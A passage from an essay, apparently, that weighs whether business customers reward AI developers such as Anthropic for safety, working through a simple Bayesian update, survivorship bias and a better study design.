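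The pessimist has somewhat more direct evidence, because Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping the promise. No developer in these cases said that it kept a hidden safeguard because customers would pay for it. Still, a company might not explain a safeguard that it never considered removing.

Anthropic's success with business customers is fairly weak evidence that they reward safety. If customers ignored safety, each of five leading developers might have a 20% chance of selling the most to businesses. If customers rewarded safety, the developer best known for it might have a 40% chance. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely, and then saw that developer sell the most, should raise their estimate that customers reward safety from 50% to only 67%. The estimate should rise even less in Anthropic's case, because Claude's strength in coding could explain the sales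 by itself.

These companies are also famous because they succeeded. A developer that spent heavily on safety, released its models late and ran out of money would probably not appear in this list, and neither would a careless developer whose customers left. Adding more cases from Anthropic wouldn't solve the problem, because its decisions all reflect the same founders, investors and competitors.

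A better study would list every developer above a certain size and record each time one tightened or loosened a safeguard, before anyone looked at the effect on sales. It would still have to estimate what each developer would otherwise have done. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to help with that estimate. If they could record the company's planned release dates and how much freedom it planned to give its agents, then check again after a new safety method arrived, they would see how much of the safety gain the company kept.
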